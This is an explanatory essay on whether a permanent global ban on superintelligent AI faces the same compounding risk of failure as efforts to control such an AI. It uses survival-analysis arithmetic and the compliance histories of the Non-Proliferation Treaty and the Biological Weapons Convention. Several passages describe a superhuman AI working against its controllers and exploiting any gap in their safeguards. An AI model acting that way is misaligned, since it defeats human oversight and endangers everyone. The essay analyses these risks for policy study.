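# Whether a global AI ban faces the same compounding risk of failure as AI control

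## The argument for a ban and the objection that it applies to the ban as well

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several AI companies aim to, and a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians want governments to forbid it. One argument for a ban is that people would have to keep a superhuman AI under control for as long as it existed, and a safeguard with even a small chance of failing each year will almost certainly fail given enough time. Supporters conclude that only a global ban makes sense. Critics reply that a ban is a safeguard too, so the same reasoning seems to count against it. A ban would also have to hold year after year, even if governments withdrew from it or laboratories cheated in secret, and while advances in computers and methods kept making ASI easier to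 build.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty uses the definition of ASI given above. Here, a ban means a global, enforced prohibition on building ASI. A permanent ban has no provision for ending, while a conditional ban ends once stated conditions hold. The ban has to be global because a national halt would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

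Control here means any method of keeping a superhuman AI from causing catastrophe once it exists. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) follows the usual division between methods that limit what an AI can do, such as confinement and off switches, and methods that shape its goals. Researchers mostly call the second kind alignment, and this section counts it as control.

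### The argument from perpetual control

Yampolskiy is the argument's best-known advocate. He compares a lasting guarantee of control to a perpetual motion machine. *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay on the same theme, opens with a remark of his from 2024, that computer scientists are promising a "perpetual safety device" which would keep every new version of an AI as safe as the one before. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

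1. People can build ASI.
2. Once an ASI exists, people have to keep control of it for as long as it exists, because one serious failure would be irreversible.
3. No safeguard has a zero chance of failure.
4. So control of an ASI fails eventually.
5. So nobody should ever build one.

Few people on either side of this debate deny that ASI is possible. Yampolskiy thinks building it mainly takes more resources. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he said that ten times the computing power still improves performance, but that spending ten times as much money does not make AI ten times safer.

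The claim that control must last as long as the AI does is more contentious. Yampolskiy defends it by a contrast with ordinary cybersecurity. Someone whose account is hacked can get a new password and a new credit card, but humanity has no replacement. The AI would also keep learning, rewriting itself and dealing with people who want to misuse it, so safety at launch would guarantee little about its behavior decades later. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes a friend of its author who complains that people treat alignment as a single step, when they would have to align the first general AI, then its more capable successor, then the one after that. But a single step could be enough if the first ASI kept its goals stable and made sure that its successors shared them. People would then take the risk only once, at the beginning, so it would not accumulate.

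Yampolskiy bases his claim that no safeguard is perfect on the limits of verification, the attempt to prove that a program does what its designers intended. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that more effort can raise confidence to 99.9 percent and higher but never to 100, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will still run into trouble. In his 2020 paper, he concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", which he considers not good enough when humanity could be lost.

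Stop AI, a group that campaigns through non-violent civil disobedience, argues that people should never build a general AI or an ASI because no experiment could ever show that it will stay safe forever. Because this argument rests on the limits of evidence, it does not assume that control eventually fails. It would apply even to a perfectly safe AI, since nobody could find out that it was safe.

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that every method of control will be merely probabilistic and that an ASI would find and exploit any remaining gap, however small. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that no real-world solution is perfect and that solutions are either "good enough" or not.

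Leike has a point, because a chance of failure above zero does not make failure certain, even over unlimited time. The yearly chance could shrink quickly enough for the total to stay small. The argument therefore works only if the yearly chance does not shrink that quickly. Yampolskiy thinks it will not, because the gap in intelligence is widening and defenders can keep up for a while but not indefinitely. That is plausible if the AI is working against its controllers, but much less plausible if alignment has worked, since an aligned AI would not try to get past them and might help find the remaining faults.

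His 2020 paper is also less certain that AI control is impossible than his interviews suggest. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who cautions that anyone who calls safe AI impossible is making a claim about every design that anyone will ever think of, and that one counterexample would refute it. The paper states that the control problem has no solution, but shortly afterwards says that nobody currently knows with any confidence whether it can be solved.

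Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where the two camps disagree. They used several large language models to break down the reasoning in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into stated and unstated premises. They inferred one unstated premise in Yampolskiy's reasoning, that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. They then compared his reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the dangers are manageable. The two men agree that human extinction would be unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ over how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear after each breakthrough, as they have before. If he is right about recovery, control can fail occasionally without causing extinction,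 and the argument for a ban loses its urgency whatever the failure rate is.

The argument that nobody should ever build ASI because control would eventually fail also assumes that people can keep from building it. When the host of The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast on the future of civilization, asked Yampolskiy whether the world could stop at simpler tools, he replied that "not doing things is very easy".

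### The symmetry objection

The symmetry objection denies that it is easy. In the same form as the argument for a ban, it runs:

1. People can build ASI, and they stay able to while a ban lasts. (Shared, with the addition that the ability persists.)
2. A permanent ban has to hold for as long as anyone could build ASI, because one successful violation produces the thing that the ban exists to prevent. (Parallel, with the ban in the place of control.)
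3. No safeguard has a zero chance of failure. (Shared without change.)
4. So a permanent ban fails eventually.
5. So a permanent ban delays ASI and does not prevent it.

Anyone who accepts the original argument has already granted most of this, but can still dispute whether a ban has to hold in the sense that control does. Yampolskiy's remark about not doing things is true of a single person or company, but not of a whole world in which some government or group might see an advantage in going ahead and somebody has to monitor them all.

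Supporters of a ban have themselves acknowledged that it may not hold indefinitely. Yampolskiy told Lex Fridman in 2024 that training a frontier model was then comparable to the Manhattan Project in cost and people, but that "regulation will not help" if a desktop computer is enough five years later. Stop AI wants to outlaw AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations), but warns in its proposal that this cap will have to come down as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt, concede that monitoring cannot last forever. Scher and colleagues write that their agreement should last as long as necessary but "that may not be practical". Among the many ways it might fail, they mention countries outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects in countries inside it. They also foresee leaders having to weigh the risk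 that a covert project builds ASI against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves.

A reader's comment under *Designing for perpetual control* extends the objection beyond a ban. The commenter observes that humanity is also a system that keeps learning and changing without end, and that its chance of destroying itself also accumulates. On this view, a world without ASI isn't permanently safe either, and the risks look high whichever route we take. The observation is fair, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the routes because it applies to all of them. If every long future contains a disaster, the useful comparison is how likely and how bad the disasters are on each route.

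If any chance of failure is enough to reject control, it is also enough to reject a permanent ban. Yampolskiy says safety must be "a hundred percent indefinitely", and no treaty has ever come near that. A supporter of a ban whose whole case is that control will inevitably fail must therefore give up either the ban or the standard. The sensible course is to give up the standard and argue that a ban is the better of two imperfect safeguards. Supporters could then defend a ban as "good enough", in Leike's phrase, but their opponents could defend control the same way, and admitting that control might fail would no longer be enough to lose them the argument.

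The objection does not by itself establish that a ban is no better than control, because two policies that both fail eventually can differ in how long they last and in what happens afterwards. If a ban would last two centuries and control ten years, hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. After a ban fails, somebody builds an ASI and people face the problem of controlling it, perhaps with more knowledge than they have now and perhaps with less time to act, whereas under the premises of the argument for a ban, nobody gets another try after control fails.

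A ban is also less like control than the two lists suggest. A ban can survive a breach, whereas control, as Yampolskiy describes it, cannot. If inspectors find a secret data centre in time, governments can close it, and the ban ends only if a violator reaches ASI. Hunt's point about tiny holes concerns an adversary far more intelligent than its guards, while the people who would break a ban are about as clever as those who would enforce it. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that societies have never made a human being safe, but have managed because all humans have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain an individual. He meant this as a reason to despair of controlling ASI, but it is equally a reason to expect a ban enforced against humans to fail less often than control would, at least until violators have very capable AI to help them.

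The comparison goes against the ban if alignment is a single step, which *Designing for perpetual control* denies. People would then run the risk of ASI once, while the risk of a broken ban would return every year, so the symmetry objection would understate the ban's relative risk. The argument for a ban therefore depends on the claim that control has to be perpetual, while the objection does not.

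### Which proposals the objection reaches

The objection concerns safeguards that must last, and proposals to restrain AI differ greatly in how long they are meant to last. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI think tank, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. Compounding risk was not a flaw in this proposal, because six months is too short for much risk to build up.

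The 2026 calls to pace development are similar in this respect. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Yampolskiy also pointed to a letter in which perhaps 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the government to create the means for them to slow down. These are requests for slower development rather than a ban, so the objection barely applies to them. The argument from perpetual control still applies in full, because an ASI that arrives a few years later would still need to be controlled for as long as it exists.

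The superintelligence statement that FLI launched in October 2025 asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead (text reproduced in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). It would cover AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which is a lower threshold than MIRI's. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits if scientists reach consensus in ten years, but if they never do, the prohibition would be permanent, which the statement does not ask for.

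MIRI's draft treaty has the same structure, but Scher and colleagues expect its halt to last longer, potentially for decades. They suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work, once strong controls on misuse and proliferation exist, and once a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. The objection is a serious one for an agreement that would have to survive for decades, but the treaty only has to last until the work that would make ASI safe is done. A ban with a high chance of failing within three hundred years may still have a tolerable chance of lasting thirty.

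The objection applies with full force to permanent bans. Stop AI wants one that covers not just ASI but any general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4. Yampolskiy has moved in the same direction. In 2024 he favoured a pause that would end when developers had certain capabilities, including the ability to explain, predict, control and verify their systems. The pause would become permanent only if those capabilities proved impossible. By September 2026 he was saying that "a pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban". The change is smaller than it sounds, because he believes that no one can meet the conditions he set in 2024.

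His position shows that the more certain people are that nobody can control ASI, the longer they need a ban to last, and the more exposed their ban is to the objection. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult but solvable can defend a temporary ban, but someone who thinks it is impossible has to defend a permanent one and can reasonably promise only a long delay.

### The state of a ban in October 2026

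As of early October 2026, no national or treaty ban on ASI is in force. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released its model Astra, the American senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Also in September, Yampolskiy cited as encouraging signs that leaders of top laboratories had said they might be open to pausing, and that at least two laboratories had suspended some frontier work for a couple of weeks.

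An international agreement is further off. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt, and proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Andrea Miotti (2026) argues for a treaty on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control.

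Critics answer that even if states share an interest in stopping, each still has an interest in continuing while the others stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reports one such criticism from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the October 2025 statement. The paper concludes from its own model of superpower rivalry that a moratorium need not be against a state's self-interest. It also finds that the conditions under which states would choose one currently look narrow, though there are signs that this is starting to change.

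## How to calculate the chance that a safeguard fails over many years

The argument for a ban and the symmetry objection both rely on the claim that a safeguard with some chance of failing will eventually fail. Whether that is true depends on how the chance changes over time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, works for treaties as well as for patients and machine parts. The review *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) traces the field to a table of human mortality that John Graunt drew up in 1662.

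The central quantity is the hazard, the chance that a safeguard fails in a given year, provided it has not failed before. To last n years, a safeguard has to get through the first year, then the second, and so on up to year n. The survival probability, the chance that it has not failed by then, is therefore a product:

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on the risk of falls, derives the same product for intervals that shrink towards zero. The survival probability then becomes e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole period.

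### A constant hazard

If the hazard is the same number p every year, the product simplifies to (1 − p)^n. A safeguard with a 1% hazard has a 99% chance of lasting one year and a 98.01% chance of lasting two. The table gives the chance that a safeguard lasts 10, 50 or 100 years.

| Yearly hazard | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | Average time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 1,000 years |
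| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 100 years |
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 20 years |

A safeguard with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within a hundred years. Adding the yearly chances would give 100%, which is too high because a safeguard that has already failed cannot fail again. Addition is a good approximation only while the total is small. For example, a yearly chance of 0.1% adds up to 10% over a century, and the exact chance of failure is 9.5%.

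The average time to failure is 1/p years. This is the sum of the chances that the safeguard is still working at the start of each year: 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how long people would live on average if they never aged. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The average can mislead, though, because a few very long survivals pull it up. If safeguards have a 1% chance of failing each year, half fail within 69 years, and only 37% reach the average of 100.

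A constant hazard is also the only kind that is "memory-less", as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) points out, which means that the time a safeguard has already survived does not affect its chance of surviving longer. A treaty that had held for fifty years would have the same prospects as one signed yesterday. Real treaties are probably not like that. An old one may have experienced inspectors and a habit of compliance, or its members may have grown careless. A constant hazard is a convenient starting assumption, but anyone who relies on it for a century-long forecast needs a reason to think that the hazard will stay constant.

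### When a safeguard can last forever

With a constant hazard above zero, (1 − p)^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so failure is certain in the long run. If the hazard falls over time, failure may not be certain. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in his book *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes. He supposes that the risk of human extinction is 1% in one century, 0.9% in the next and 0.81% in the one after, and keeps shrinking by a tenth each century. Multiplying the chances of surviving each century gives humanity about a 90.46% chance of never going extinct.

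Ord uses centuries, but the calculation is the same for years. If a ban has a 1% hazard in its first year and the hazard shrinks by a tenth each year, the ban has about a 90% chance of never failing. The hazards 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … add up to 10%, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. So the chance that the ban ever fails is at most 10%.

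The general rule, for hazards that are always below 100%, has two halves:

- If the yearly hazards add up to a finite total, the safeguard has a positive chance of lasting forever.
- If the total grows without limit, the safeguard fails eventually with certainty.

The proof is short. If the total is finite, then from some year onwards the remaining hazards add up to less than 1, which leaves some chance of escaping all of them. Only finitely many years come before that point, and the safeguard has some chance of getting through each. For the other half, 1 − h is never greater than e^(−h), so the survival probability is never greater than e raised to minus the total hazard. As the total grows without limit, that number goes to zero. Statisticians sometimes call the chance of never failing the "cure fraction", according to *Is there a cap on longevity?*

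The argument for a ban and the symmetry objection therefore both need the further premise that the yearly hazards have no finite total.

A safeguard can be certain to fail eventually even if its hazard keeps falling. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these hazards grows without limit, so failure is certain. But the safeguard would have an 87% chance of lasting a million years, and it would take more than 10^29 years for the chance that it had failed to reach one half. If the sum is finite, the safeguard might never fail, but the risk can still be large. For example, if a hazard of 1% shrinks by a hundredth of its value each year, the sum is 100% and the chance of never failing is about 37%, the same as the chance of lasting one century at a constant 1%. So knowing whether failure is eventually certain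 is little help in estimating the risk over any period that governments could plan for.

A constant hazard can also add up to a small total risk if it is very small and lasts for a limited time. *What is existential security* considers a risk of one in 100 trillion per year that lasts until the stars die out in perhaps a trillion years. The annual risk never falls, but the total over that period is only about 1%.

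*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) derives a similar rule by starting with some probability of war in the first year and reducing it by a constant proportion each year. The probability that war ever happens then stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. It goes to 1 if the yearly probability never falls, or if the proportion by which it falls itself shrinks at a constant rate, because the yearly probability then levels off above zero. A ban could easily follow this last pattern, because governments would close the most obvious gaps in inspection first and each later reform would achieve less. The yearly risk of losing control of an ASI could level off in the same way.

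*Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) shows that an event is certain to happen eventually if its cause can't be cancelled or used up and is supplied forever. These conditions are a useful test for both safeguards. The threat to a ban comes from people who want to build ASI and are able to. The desire might fade over generations, but the ability would not fade by itself, and better computers and algorithms would increase it. The threat to control, on Yampolskiy's account, comes from the AI itself, and successful alignment could remove that threat.

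Ord is fairly optimistic that people can keep reducing a hazard without working harder every year. Some measures, such as founding a competent institution or understanding a danger better, also reduce the risk in many later periods. An inspection agency for a ban would be one such measure, as long as its methods kept up with the technology. Ord also thinks there may be only a limited number of new dangers to discover. He recommends treating the total risk over the whole future as a budget, of which each generation uses as little as possible.

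### When nobody knows the hazard

So far the hazard has been a known number, but nobody knows it for a ban on ASI or for control of an ASI. The usual shortcut is to put a best guess into (1 − p)^n, which exaggerates the long-run risk.

Suppose a ban's yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, and never changes. If it is 0%, the ban is certain to last a century, and if it is 2%, the ban has about a 13% chance. The average of these is 57%. Using the average hazard of 1% instead would give only 37%. The two methods give the same result for the first year and nearly the same for a decade (91% and 90%), but the gap keeps growing after that. With no time limit, the ban has a 50% chance of never failing, whereas a ban with a known hazard of 1% would eventually fail.

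The estimated hazard falls the longer a ban lasts, even if the ban itself doesn't change, because a ban with a high hazard would probably have failed within a few decades. Survival is therefore evidence for a low hazard. If the yearly hazard is initially equally likely to be 0% or 2%, and the ban is still standing after a century, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the hazard is 0% from 50% to 88%. The estimated hazard for the next year falls from 1% to 0.23%.

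If no safeguard has a zero hazard, we can replace the 0% in this example with 0.01%, and the 2% with 1.99% to keep the same average. The chance of lasting a century barely changes, to 56%, but the safeguard is now certain to fail eventually under either hazard. Uncertainty about the hazard raises the chance that a safeguard lasts a long time, but the safeguard has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly hazards might add up to a finite total.

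The simple formula also goes wrong when what happens in one year affects the next. Multiplying the yearly chances is correct if each one is the chance of getting through that year given everything that came before it. People usually have an average yearly chance instead, and using it for every year assumes that the years are independent and equally risky.

Suppose that each decade independently has a 10% chance of being a time of crisis, in which a ban has a 10% hazard every year, and that the hazard is zero in other decades. The average hazard is again 1% a year. A ban then has a 93.5% chance of surviving a decade and a 51% chance of surviving ten, well above the 37% that the simple formula gives. Clustering the risk raises the chance of survival because when a ban fails early in a crisis, the dangers in the rest of that crisis make no difference.

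Events can also change the hazard, so a single value of p can't represent every way the future might go. If one country left a ban without building an ASI, others might follow, which would raise the hazard. If inspectors found a secret project just in time to stop it, frightened governments might tighten the rules and lower the hazard.

When several safeguards operate at the same time, correlation between their failures usually makes it more likely that they all fail together. If two inspection methods each miss 10% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If both tend to miss the same violations, together they may still miss 10%. Multiplying the miss rates may therefore give an estimate of the yearly hazard that is far too low, even before it is compounded over many years.

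### Hellman's estimate for nuclear deterrence

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, has used the arithmetic to argue that the world can't rely on nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Two former American defence secretaries had disagreed about this. James Schlesinger expected the United States to need its nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara thought that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". McNamara's view is very close to the argument from perpetual control.

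Hellman began in 2008 with one way deterrence might fail, a new crisis over Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports his estimates that events which could set off such a crisis happen at a rate of 6% a year, that 33% of them lead to a major crisis, and that 10% to 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% to 1% chance each year that somebody uses one. That would not necessarily lead to a full-scale nuclear war, which Hellman estimated had a 0.02% to 0.5% chance each year. He considered this a lower bound because it left out every other route to war.

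Hellman later preferred a simpler argument, which estimates the annual risk of nuclear war by ruling out values that are too high or too low. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, argues that 10% a year is almost surely too high, because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of avoiding nuclear war for sixty years. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a nuclear war. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he adds that a thousand years would include about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, at least one of which would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves 1% as the nearest order of magnitude, with a range from about 0.3% to 3%. For a child expected to live 85 years, the lifetime risk would be 25% at the bottom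 of the range and 92% at the top.

James Scouras, a former chief scientist in a Pentagon office concerned with weapons of mass destruction, warned Hellman that a detailed calculation would need great care to keep biases out of its conclusion. He thought the order-of-magnitude argument more appropriate at that stage. Hellman reports that one of President Kennedy's advisers saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange in the Cuban crisis and another put it at one in a hundred, while Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. A calculation that combines several estimates that vary this much can produce almost any answer.

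The argument by elimination is weaker for low hazards, because sixty-six years without a nuclear war are good evidence against an annual hazard of 10% but very weak evidence against 0.1%. Such a record has about a 52% chance of occurring at a hazard of 1% and a 94% chance at 0.1%, so it slightly favours the lower figure. Hellman's lower limit depends on his judgement about how dangerous crises are, and he supports it with an informal poll in which most of roughly a thousand people agreed that 0.1% seemed too low.

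His constant hazard is also a simplification, as he admits. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in those 66 years, but he uses a constant for forecasts because nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that would be a rise from about 1% a year to about 17%.

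That is a fair way to estimate the risk in an average year, but over a century Hellman's uncertainty about the annual risk also matters. If annual risks of 0.3%, 1% and 3% are equally likely, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a hundred years is 38%, whereas putting their average into the simple formula gives 24%. The risk is alarming either way, so his case for reducing it still holds. McNamara's prediction that nations *will* be destroyed also assumes that states never permanently lower the annual risk. An estimate for a ban on ASI would be rougher than Hellman's, since no such ban has been in force for even one year.

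### State risk and transition risk

Risk compounds over time only when the danger recurs. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes recurring risks from risks that people take once. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent in it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from moving from one situation to another and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a transition risk.

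Yampolskiy would disagree, and much of his dispute with Bostrom is about this classification. Hunt and Yampolskiy have compared building advanced AI to Russian roulette. Bostrom replies that it is more like a dangerous heart operation. Without the operation, the patient runs a small risk of dying every day, and that risk accumulates. The operation is much more dangerous than any one of those days, but a patient who survives it can expect many more years. In this comparison, the world *without* ASI has the state risk. Bostrom grants that ASI may not arrive at a single moment, but thinks his reasoning also applies to a gradual launch. His reasoning does not apply to an AI that people have to keep guarding after launch, because his simple model includes a risk of AI catastrophe only at the launch.

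The table below applies the distinction to four arrangements. It assumes that the yearly hazards of a ban (b) and of control (c) are constant, and q is the risk of the passage to ASI.

| Arrangement | Kind of risk | Chance that it works for n years | In the unlimited long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | State risk | (1 − b)^n | 0 |
| Permanent control | Transition risk, then state risk | (1 − q) × (1 − c)^n | 0 |
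| Ban for m years, then passage to a lastingly safe AI | State risk for m years, then transition risk | (1 − b)^m × (1 − q), once the passage is over | (1 − b)^m × (1 − q) |
| Immediate passage to a lastingly safe AI | Transition risk | 1 − q | 1 − q |

The symmetry objection is right that a permanent ban and permanent control both carry a state risk without end, but a temporary ban carries one only while it lasts. If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting thirty years. If the transition afterwards to a lastingly safe AI, meaning one that stays safe without further human effort, has a 10% risk of failure, the chance that both succeed is 67%. Failure would not always be catastrophic, because someone who broke the ban might still build a safe ASI. Hellman remarks about nuclear war that a yearly risk that would be unacceptable over a century might be acceptable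 over a decade.

The two kinds of risk are less distinct than the table suggests. A one-time passage is a case in which the hazard is q at first and zero afterwards, so the total is finite. A hazard that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year is nearly as concentrated, since half of its total risk comes in the first seven years. Control might look like this if an ASI helped people find and repair its remaining faults, and the need for perpetual control would then no longer be much of an objection. But if every new version brought new dangers of the same size, the hazard would never fall, and Yampolskiy's conclusion would follow.

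According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's 2014 book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. This gives some support to waiting. If he was right, a delay adds little danger as long as it makes the transition safer. But those state risks did not include the chance that a ban breaks down during the wait. A temporary ban adds that risk to every year of delay, so a longer wait is worthwhile only while the transition is getting safer quickly enough to make up for it.

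## What earlier international prohibitions show about how often bans are broken

Nobody can directly measure the yearly risk that a ban on ASI would fail, but three earlier international bans are old enough to give a rough idea of how often such bans fail: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

A violation is a serious breach of a treaty's rules. It defeats the treaty's purpose only if it brings about what the treaty exists to prevent. For example, a government that hides a nuclear laboratory from inspectors violates the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but doesn't defeat its purpose unless it builds a bomb. The yearly rates below are the number of cases, counting each offending country once, divided by the number of years up to 2026.

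### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep theirs.

Four more countries have built nuclear weapons since 1970. Encyclopedia of Military Science's *Proliferation, Nuclear* dates the first tests to 1974 for India, 1998 for Pakistan and 2006 for North Korea. South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s. Israel is not in this count because it has probably had nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Four new nuclear states in 56 years is a rate of about 7% a year.

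India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined only in 1991, so none of the three broke it by building a bomb. North Korea was a member until January 2003, when it withdrew, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The History of Nuclear Proliferation*. It tested a bomb three years later. If we count only countries that had joined the treaty, one built a bomb in 56 years, a rate of about 1.8% a year.

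Violations are more common. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) lists six countries that the IAEA found in non-compliance: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). That is about 11% a year. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) also covers South Korea and Egypt, which the agency investigated in 2004 and 2005. The agency's board never declared either country non-compliant, but *Exposing nuclear non compliance* describes both as "effectively cases of non-compliance". Including them raises the rate to 14%.

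The count depends partly on politics. Carlson points out that there is still no accepted definition of non-compliance. Diversion of nuclear material to weapons is hard to prove, so the board may act when the agency merely cannot verify that none has occurred. Governments sit on the board, and Findlay reports political controversy over every case. In Iran's case, the board passed a series of resolutions, beginning in June 2020, in which it asked about possible undeclared activities without formally finding the country non-compliant (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*). The board made that finding in June 2025, its first against Iran in almost twenty years (Reuters, *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say*, 2025).

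Some violations have been detected early and others late. Iraq's clandestine weapons programme came to light only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. According to NTI, a nonproliferation organisation, a loophole had kept undeclared facilities out of reach of IAEA inspectors. The IAEA board responded to the discoveries in Iraq, and to a hidden reprocessing plant in North Korea, with a programme to strengthen inspections, which probably made later violations of the treaty less likely. North Korea is a less encouraging case, because the IAEA found it in non-compliance thirteen years before its first nuclear test and nobody stopped it.

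Enforcement can also weaken with time. When the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. The board reported Iran again in September 2026, after Iran had denied inspectors access to sites bombed by the United States and Israel. Action is unlikely this time, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any response. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament were debating in November whether to leave the treaty. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying Iran had made no such decision.

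### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

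The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, so the Soviet Union was in breach from the day the convention took effect. The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were on standby to start producing biological agents if the leadership expected a major war, and together they could have made thousands of tons within a year.

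An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused it. Much stronger evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British officials raised the matter with Soviet leaders up to fifteen times in 1990 and 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme's existence in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force.

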